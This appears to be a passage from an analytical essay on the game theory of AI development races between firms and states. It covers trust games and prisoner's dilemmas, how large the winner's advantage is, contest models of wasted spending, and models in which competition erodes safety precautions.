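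Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the opposite side in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust game. They grant the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other state and that states care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be deadly to its makers if they lost control of it. A rival that saw it coming would have good reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in command of it could seize power at home. A state that raced alone would have to survive all three dangers to benefit, so it would prefer that nobody raced.

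In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if the methods for checking compliance were "far from perfect."

They also describe a much less encouraging case. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Because it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, it takes the smaller risk and builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. The first example is also a trust game, but it requires only about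 11% trust. Most of the difference comes from how badly things go for a state that races alone. The second example includes the danger of losing control but leaves out war and the collapse of democracy.

Other writers divide along similar lines. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant policy is sabotage. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that racing to superintelligence is not always dominant and that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but leaves open whether the conditions for that exist now. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as based on a prisoner's dilemma and rejects that picture. These writers could all accept the same formulas and still disagree, as they do, about how dangerous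 haste is and how much a winner would gain.

The danger of war does less to deter a company than a state from racing alone, because rival companies are not going to bomb each other's data centres. But losing the race also does less harm to a company, which makes racing less attractive. The danger of losing control of AI is as great for companies as for states. If the people in charge believe that haste adds even a few percentage points to the chance of extinction, and they value their own lives as much as most people do, then the game between two companies is probably a trust game. If they think the added risk is one in ten thousand, it may well be a prisoner's dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same division in a model of two firms. When the risk is low, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop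 if and only if its rival stops.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good, so that society could adjust, but that it would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who appeared with him, thought that AI better than humans at everything might be only a year or two away, and he also wanted more time: "I wish we had five to 10 years." According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, someone on another panel asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in, and he answered, "I think so."

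Transformer concluded that the two men were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but neither would do it alone. Fudenberg and Koh, who open their paper with the same remarks, take them to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the situation a trust game. The remarks fit both games, for the same reason that Axios' description did. Nobody asked Hassabis whether he would keep going if he knew that everyone else had stopped and that nobody could punish him.

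Amodei gave a more informative explanation when the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him that he could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out."

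Amodei seems to have two games in mind. An agreement needs enforcement if the other side would break it even while you kept to it, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or if you can't be sure what the other side wants. In a trust game, the two players need only convince each other that they will hold back. Amodei's confidence about Hassabis suggests that he sees the game between their companies as something like a trust game. It could also be a prisoner's dilemma that they expect to escape because they will deal with each other repeatedly. Either way, he named China as the obstacle to a slowdown and did not claim that competition between American companies makes one impossible. If he is right, the belief that no developer can slow down depends mainly on what Chinese developers would do and how far behind they are.

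The remarks show that both men think a joint slowdown would be better than the present pace, but they don't show what either would do if the other stopped. In Grace's game with a 50% risk, a builder gets −1 if its rival passes and −6 if its rival builds too, so even a player that intends to build would like its rival to pass. An executive who planned to race could therefore gain by saying that he would be happy to pause. The session also included nobody from OpenAI or xAI, so Amodei's confidence covered only two of the four leading American developers.

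### "They will build it anyway"

Grace's friends raised a serious objection to her argument. It assumes that the other side will build powerful AI whatever you do, that humanity has a small chance of surviving, and that the future would be somewhat better in your hands than in theirs. In that case, they told her, you should race, because if humanity does survive, the whole future is at stake.

In the basic model, a developer whose rival is certain to build does better by building too, as long as the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*L*. That threshold is 90% when *L* = 10 and 99.9% when *L* = 1,000. If defeat would be bad enough, a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival is enough to justify racing.

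Grace doubts that defeat would be so bad. She suggests that if the other side managed to control its AI, it would have vast intelligence to help it, and that any group of humans in that position might have a similar chance of creating a very good world. Her friends replied that the others might be more foolish and permanently lock in a badly thought-out version of their values. That worry makes more sense between rival political systems than between companies. An Anthropic employee may trust Anthropic more than Google, but it is hard to believe that a future shaped by Google would be nearly as bad for that employee as death. If a developer would lose only twice as much from defeat as from building, the limit falls to 50%.

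A bigger weakness of the objection is its assumption that the small chance of survival is fixed, when a second racer may reduce it. If a rival is certain to race, and leaving aside the cost of building, joining is worthwhile only if it removes a smaller share of that chance than *L*/*D*. If a disaster is ten times as bad as defeat, a developer should join only if doing so removes less than a tenth of the chance of survival. Cutting that chance from 50% to 40% would be too much, and so would cutting it from 10% to 8%, since both remove a fifth of it. A slim chance of survival therefore does not justify adding danger. The developer could also put its effort to other uses, such as safety work that might protect everyone, including the rival.

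The friends' argument also holds only if the rival is almost certain to build. With *D* = 100, *L* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, racing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival builds is above 92%. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible and adds that a player can influence what its opponent does. In a trust game, a developer that announces that its rivals will never stop gives them a reason to keep going.

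Sometimes, though, a developer is right to be certain that its rival will race. The rival may have already spent the money and trained most of the model, or said openly that it thinks the danger is imaginary. If one more racer would add little to the risk and coming second would be a heavy loss, joining is the best selfish choice, even for a developer that wishes the race had never started.

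## How much more the winner gets than the runner-up

How much a developer would lose by coming second depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first developer to arrive is than those that arrive later. The advantage can range from nothing to the winner taking everything. People who say that a developer would lose too much by slowing down usually assume that the winner takes nearly everything, often without explaining what the winner would get.

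People who talk about winning the AI race may have any of three prizes in mind. The first is market share, which rivals can divide, and a developer with a fifth of the market still has a business. The second is control of the technology's direction, such as which safety practices become standard and what values developers train into the models that everyone uses. Arriving early helps a developer gain that control, but a latecomer with a popular model also has some influence. The third and largest prize is decisive military or political dominance, which only one party can hold.

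People can easily confuse these prizes, for example by citing the danger of Chinese dominance to justify racing another American company for customers.

### What the size of the prize does to the choice

In Grace's game, a developer that builds alone takes 10 units from its rival, and each player loses 10 units in a disaster. If the lone builder takes only 2 units and the disaster loss stays the same, the risk at which building stops being dominant falls from 45% to about 8%, and the risk at which passing becomes dominant falls from 90% to 50%.

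| Units a lone builder takes | Building is dominant below | Passing is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% |
| 5 | 27% | 80% |
| 2 | 8% | 50% |

Two people who agree that the risk of disaster is 20% can therefore disagree about whether to race. Someone who thinks the winner gets 10 is in a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks the winner gets 2 is in a trust game. The top row is for someone who thinks losing the race is twice as bad as the disaster.

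The RAND model of two countries gives a similar result. When first place is worth 100 and second place 20, accelerating alone adds 24 to a country's payoff, which outweighs a shared loss of 10. When second place is worth 80, accelerating alone adds only 6, so a country that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also models rivalry between states, includes the winner's advantage among the variables that determine whether the outcome is a race or a moratorium.

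Rivals could also make the prize smaller on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, because they would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. In Grace's game, a binding promise to give back 8 of the 10 captured units would move the players from the second row of the table to the last. They would have to make the promise before they knew who would win, since the winner would have no reason to make it afterwards.

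### The case for a near-total prize

The largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a technological or other superiority that is enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* summarises the usual argument that AGI could provide such an advantage, then criticises it. According to that argument, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together would greatly speed up economic and technological progress. It concludes that the country controlling them would become far richer and more advanced than its rivals, and would then turn that superiority into military power.

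In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead in AI could be decisive in war. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a billion automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

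He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems quickly build better AI systems.

The Gulf War is better evidence that a long lead would be decisive than that a short one would. If progress runs at ten times its normal speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, which matches the technology gap in that war. A three-month lead equals only two and a half years, and armies with equipment that much older can still fight well. For a lead of a few months to be decisive, progress would have to be much faster still, or the first superintelligent systems would have to be able to do something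 that older forces could not survive, such as shutting them down by hacking.

A winner with that much power could also make its position permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the winner could forcibly stop every other AI programme. It also quotes Amodei's hope that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage" over autocracies. The winner would then have military dominance and control over how AI develops, and second place would be worth very little.

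Later defenders have looked for a route to dominance that doesn't involve force. When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones after AGI, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output. The largest economy's share of world output would then rise above 99%.

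The argument weakens as Forethought accounts for more real-world conditions. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest, although its lead in AI might get it there. Followers can also copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

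A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees about the effort required, arguing that spying and leaking happen at human speed and would not keep up with a country whose technology was advancing 100 times faster than normal. This is a good point about ideas that people have to read and understand, but a weaker one about stolen models. A follower that stole a copy of the leader's automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner warns.

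In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations for RAND in which one of two economic blocs gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gap between them closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those runs, 96% included an intelligence explosion. In nearly all of the remaining 4%, the leader reached that income ratio by spending its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and learn more from using it.

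Those percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions more than the likely future. One number in the model determines whether a lead in technology shrinks or compounds. Sytsma drew this number at random from between −0.3 and 0.5 for each run. Any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five runs in eight assumed one from the start. The model also assumes that AI systems stay under control. The model is more useful for showing what dominance would require than for estimating how likely dominance is.

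### Why the first to arrive might not dominate

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions almost every step between arriving first and dominating everyone else, starting with the idea that dominance comes with a particular level of AI. Suppose that AI systems pass through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a country could reach every level first and never dominate anybody, because dominance requires a big lead.

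They also doubt that better AI quickly becomes military power. Some researchers who have looked at earlier general-purpose technologies conclude that armies depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has also been fairly slow. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection from sceptics, who say that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. This objection applies more to drones and missile interceptors than to hacking, which needs no factories.

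A leader must also stop its rivals from catching up. If each improvement takes more resources than the one before, leading is harder than following. Followers can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which protects against top-priority operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is easy and wants the companies to protect their secrets better. Until they do, a developer that races ahead may have to share the gains with whoever steals its model.

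Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect that a state facing domination by a rival might attack the rival's data centres first. A company that seemed close to dominating the world would have to deal with its own government.

Finally, a winner has to control the AI it has built. An intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to get a very big lead, but it is also one of the easiest ways to lose control of AI. If that happened, no human would hold the advantage. Even a winner that kept control would face other dangers, such as people gradually handing power to AI because of competition, so it could not safely use its power for whatever it liked.

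Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive. But a case with many steps can be weak even if each step is likely. If five independent steps each had an 80% chance of being right, the whole case would have only a 33% chance. The steps here are not independent, though. A very fast intelligence explosion would widen the lead and leave rivals less time to copy, steal or attack, so several steps could come true together. It would also make the last step, staying in control, less likely.

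The effect on the game is smaller than they suggest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the payoff for both racing to 1, because racing is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt the winner's dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a player whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But if the rival races, a player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a player should race if it sees any chance that its rival will.

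Holding back makes sense under uncertainty only if a lone racer gets less than 3. If a lone racer gets 2.5, a player should hold back when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a reason to set the payoff that low, because their numbers leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the danger of extinction as well as on doubts about the prize.

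A single company is even less likely to achieve dominance. Forethought imagines a company that gets a monopoly on the best AI and then needs more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion before a competitor caught up. Forethought originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, but later decided that faster doubling was more plausible. It still considers the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene. A company's realistic prize is therefore mostly market share and some influence over the technology.

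### How competition uses up the prize

Even a large prize can be worth little to the companies competing for it, because they may spend most of its value trying to win. In a simple contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A's expected payoff is 100*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

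A should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount, and the equation becomes 100/(4*a*) = 1. Each spends 25, a quarter of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so it nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average. If both had agreed to spend almost nothing, their chances would have been the same and each would have netted about 50 on average.

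Neither developer can fix this alone. If A cuts its spending to 10 while B stays at 25, A's chance of winning drops to 29% and its payoff falls from 25 to about 19. If B spent only 4, A would get 46 by matching it but 64 by spending 16. So racing can be each developer's best reply even when it uses up half the value of the prize, and a developer that complains the competition is ruinous may still be right to stay in it.

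The developers waste less when the gap between first and second place is smaller. Suppose the same 100 is split so that the winner gets 60 and the runner-up gets 40. The developers are now competing only for the extra 20, so each spends 5 and nets 45 on average. That is nearly twice what each would net in a winner-takes-all market of the same size.

Economists found the same waste in models of patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which a firm that spends more on research is likely to finish sooner, and its chance of winning is its share of the total research effort. The firms spend more than is best for them as a group, because each ignores the harm its success does to the others' chances. When more firms join, each spends less, but the invention still arrives earlier and each firm's expected profit falls. If research becomes more productive per dollar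 as a firm spends more, up to a point, new firms keep entering until none expects a profit.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) similarly found that competition can make research faster than is best for society. The firms in their model may also take too few risks in choosing what to research. These models leave out shared disasters, which would be a further harm from going too fast.

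Firms in Loury's model cannot really get ahead of one another. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in models of this kind, a firm's past research does not improve its present chance of success. This assumption fits a search for a lucky discovery better than it fits AI development, where each AI model builds on the one before.

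Developers can also waste the prize by releasing too early. Suppose that releasing a model first is worth 10 more than releasing it second, and that each month of skipped preparation lowers the first developer's payoff by 1. If B plans to release at the ideal time, A gains by releasing slightly earlier. B can then gain by releasing earlier still, and so on, until the first release comes ten months too soon and its developer is no better off than the one that waited. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of being beaten makes two firms' profits equal in this way. They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt the technology late, which is the best shared outcome for them. The equal-profit result does not always hold for more than two firms, and AI has at least four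 leading developers.

Winning every round may not help either. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) models two firms that compete on price and decide when to adopt each new technology. The same firm adopts first every time, yet its total profit, after discounting, is zero. The result need not hold if the firms compete in other ways, such as by choosing how much to produce. Still, a developer could have the best model year after year and spend everything it gained from the lead on keeping it.

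### Whether being first has paid

Many early studies found that the first company in a market kept a large share of it for a long time. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these studies had left out the pioneers that failed, since a company that has gone out of business can't answer a survey. They used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led each market early in its growth did much better, even though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

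This is good evidence against the idea that first place is automatically worth a lot, though a company that arrived 13 years late in AI would probably not do so well. The evidence also concerns ordinary products, and unlike a new brand of soap, an AI model may help to invent its successor.

OpenAI took an early lead with ChatGPT in late 2022. Google seemed far behind, but Aschenbrenner wrote that a year and a half later it was "putting up a very serious fight." OpenAI also lost its lead among business customers. Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that latecomers can do very well.

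Customers switch suppliers less often than these shifts suggest. In a survey Menlo published in mid-2025, only 11% of respondents had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from their existing supplier. An early developer may therefore keep many of its first customers and still lose the market, because most growth comes from new customers and new uses. Being first is worth more if customers rarely switch, but a developer that wins them with a rushed model may have trouble keeping them.

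A developer has little time to profit from being ahead because prices fall quickly. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop came from cheaper computing and better methods, which also lower the leader's costs, so it does not measure lost profits. Forethought expects competition to greatly affect who benefits from AGI. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices, but if several compete, their customers may keep most of the gains.

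The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 looked like more evidence that leads do not last, since a Chinese developer seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A short companion article to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns against giving this evidence too much weight, because two rivals can have equally good models while one earns far more from using them and can then buy more hardware. On that view, a developer that releases a model three months late may lose little if it keeps its customers and its access to computing power. If it loses those, it could fall behind even with a model as good as any rival's.

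## How much safety a developer buys by going slower

A developer that releases a model three months late loses part of the advantage of being early. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much danger it removes and who would have suffered from that danger.

### Harms to the developer and harms to everyone

When a rushed product fails, part of the harm falls on the company that made it. Customers leave, injured people sue, and the next product is harder to sell, so a developer has a selfish reason to prevent these harms. Suppose extra testing costs 10 units and removes a 20% chance of a failure that does 100 units of harm. The testing prevents 20 units of harm on average, so a developer that would bear all of it should test. But if three quarters of the harm would fall on rivals and the public, testing saves the developer only 5 units, and a selfish developer skips it.

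A shared disaster is the extreme case, because everyone suffers and a selfish developer counts only its own losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats ignoring others' losses as one of three parts of the pressure to race, along with impatience and the contest itself. A shared disaster need not kill anyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology, which would hurt careful companies as much as the careless one.

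Courts can shift some of this shared harm onto the company that caused it by making it pay its victims. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but not enough on its own, and he quotes Amodei to the same effect. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, and another is that nobody would be left to sue after the worst disasters.

### A race in which safety costs speed

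*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each increase in safety slows it by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

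A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is large, a team can gain little by being reckless.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the team gains *es* each time it wins instead of losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and the teams choose complete safety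 if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more.

This formula shows why more teams make the race more dangerous. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but it gains just as much by cutting corners. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and accept a 60% chance of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed.

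If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.

If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the strongest team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level *s* by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its average payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It therefore stays behind only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it accepts 40%.

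The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can see that it needs to take more risks. News of a huge lead reduces the danger by less than bad news increases it, since a team cannot be more than completely safe. The effect may not be so one-sided in other models. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart.

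More teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capabilities. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely when there are many teams. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The alarming figures depend heavily on enmity. In this model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to fear from a disaster if it is about to lose. Few executives can feel that way about a competitor. If dying in a disaster is 20 times as bad for them as coming second, their enmity is 0.05. For four teams with *μ* = 1, lowering the enmity from 1 to 0.05 reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to zero when teams know nothing, and from 80% to about 10% when they know everything.

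The improvement is smaller when teams know only their own capabilities. The chance of disaster is then 30% with an enmity of 0.05, and still 20% with no enmity, even though teams that don't care who wins have no conflict of interest. The risk remains because a team that becomes more careful on its own just lets a less careful team win. Complete safety for everyone would also be an equilibrium, and a better one for all of them, but they would have to trust each other to reach it.

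The model also overstates how cautious selfish teams would be, because it assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Slowing down therefore removes an enormous danger in the model. If carelessness instead carries a risk *r* of disaster, teams that know nothing choose complete safety only when *r* is at least *en*/*μ*, which is 20% for the four teams with an enmity of 0.05. At a risk of 10%, all four drop their precautions completely, even though they think a disaster is 20 times as bad as losing.

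Sharing the prize would help, because it makes losing less bad. Bova and colleagues add a pledge by every firm to donate part of its profits if it wins. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize to causes they like almost as much as their own success, so that their enmity towards the donations is only 0.2. An enmity of 0.8 between the firms then acts like one of 0.44, and a leader with a gap of 0.4 can raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. But every firm has to sign, and a winner might be powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

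### When careless developers win out

Competition can also make a developer neglect harms that would fall only on itself. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race in which a disaster strikes only the player that was careless. The players need *W* rounds of work to win a large prize *B*, and in each round they share a smaller benefit *b* from the products they already have. A player that plays SAFE pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. A player that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. (In this model, *s* stands for speed rather than safety.)

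A player that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. One that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. In each round, others may also notice unsafe play, and the unsafe player then loses that round's benefit.

Players in the population tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out their best replies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

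When the final prize is much bigger than the earnings along the way, the costs and benefits of each round hardly matter. If the prize is worth 100 for each round of safe work and unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
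| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, being unsafe is the dominant strategy, and both players are better off for it because reaching the prize sooner is worth the danger. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only when the risk, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. At 60%, being unsafe is still dominant, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

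When *p* is 70%, the players are in a trust game, but unsafe play still takes over the population. A player that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe has an expected payoff of 25 from being safe and about 34 from being unsafe. Safe play takes over only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% here. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, the players end up unsafe, although they would all do better if they were all safe.

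With five players instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single unsafe player can take the prize from all the others. The limits stay the same if a disaster also wipes out the safe player's earnings, because a safe player facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has very little else to lose.

Even if unsafe players are only 5% faster, the range in which players end up unsafe against their common interest runs from about 5% to 68%. Such a small advantage matters because the slower player loses the whole prize, however narrowly it loses. But real AI developers that finish a few weeks late usually still have a business.

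The payoffs also leave out one of the best selfish reasons to be careful: a careless rival may fail. A safe player gets nothing even when the unsafe player ahead of it has a disaster. If the survivor collected the whole prize, then at a 60% risk, staying safe against an unsafe rival would be worth 60, and being unsafe too would be worth 48. A player would still gain by being the only unsafe one, but being unsafe would no longer be the best response to an unsafe rival. This applies only when a disaster is limited to the player that causes it, since nobody collects the prize after a disaster that destroys everyone.

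When the race is very long, the earnings from each round matter more than the final prize. An unsafe player that is 1.5 times as fast gets 60% of the round's sales instead of half, which is a much smaller advantage than winning everything. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no chance of getting caught, conditionally safe players do better than unsafe ones when the risk of disaster exceeds 25%, but two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only when it exceeds 50%. Between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking, because the players are more careful than is good for them.

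That recommendation is somewhat doubtful because the calculation counts only the players' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public. It also assumes that a conditionally safe player that has switched to unsafe play never has a disaster of its own. If a disaster wipes out both players' earnings, the lower limit rises from 25% to 50%, and the range of excessive caution disappears. Sharing the harm therefore makes caution less rewarding, as in the testing example.

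Copying rivals is at least realistic, since people who played a similar race also based their choices on what their opponents had just done (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

### When safety work also protects a rival

In both of these models, safety work makes only a developer's own system safer. Grace built a model in which safety work can also protect the rival. Two players divide their effort between safety and capability, and more work on capability raises a player's chance of building AGI first. Each player's total safety is its own safety work plus some fraction of the other's.

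In one example Grace found, the player's best choice is to do as much safety work as possible, even though the situation sounds like a clear case for racing. AGI built with no safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capability and is less wise than the player, with a 5% chance of spoiling the future even if its AGI is safe. Moving from no safety work to the maximum cuts the player's chance of being first from 50% to zero, but half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival.

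A rough calculation shows why. Let the best future be worth 100, doom 0 and a mediocre future either 5 or −5, and assume that unsafe AGI turns out as well as safe AGI if it causes neither doom nor lock-in. With no safety work, the player and the rival are equally likely to win, and their victories are worth about 86 and 82 respectively, for an average of 84. With maximum safety work, the rival is certain to win, but its AGI is now halfway to being safe, so its victory is worth about 88.

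The player loses only about 2 points by giving up its chance to win, because winning recklessly is not much better for it than its rival winning recklessly. Slowing down also makes the rival safer, which adds more than 6 points. The numbers are invented, and Grace admits that the model has many flaws, but it still shows that a developer can gain by slowing down even when its rival is certain to race.

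The result depends a lot on how much of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. If the player's chance of winning falls steadily as it does more safety work, doing the maximum amount is best only when at least 47% carries over, so Grace's figure of 50% is barely enough. If nothing carries over, the player should put about a third of its effort into safety, which protects the world if it wins.

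A worse rival would also change the answer. If the rival had more than a 13% chance of spoiling the future with safe AGI, the player would do better with no safety work than with the maximum, because the player's unsafe victory would be worth more than the rival's safe one.

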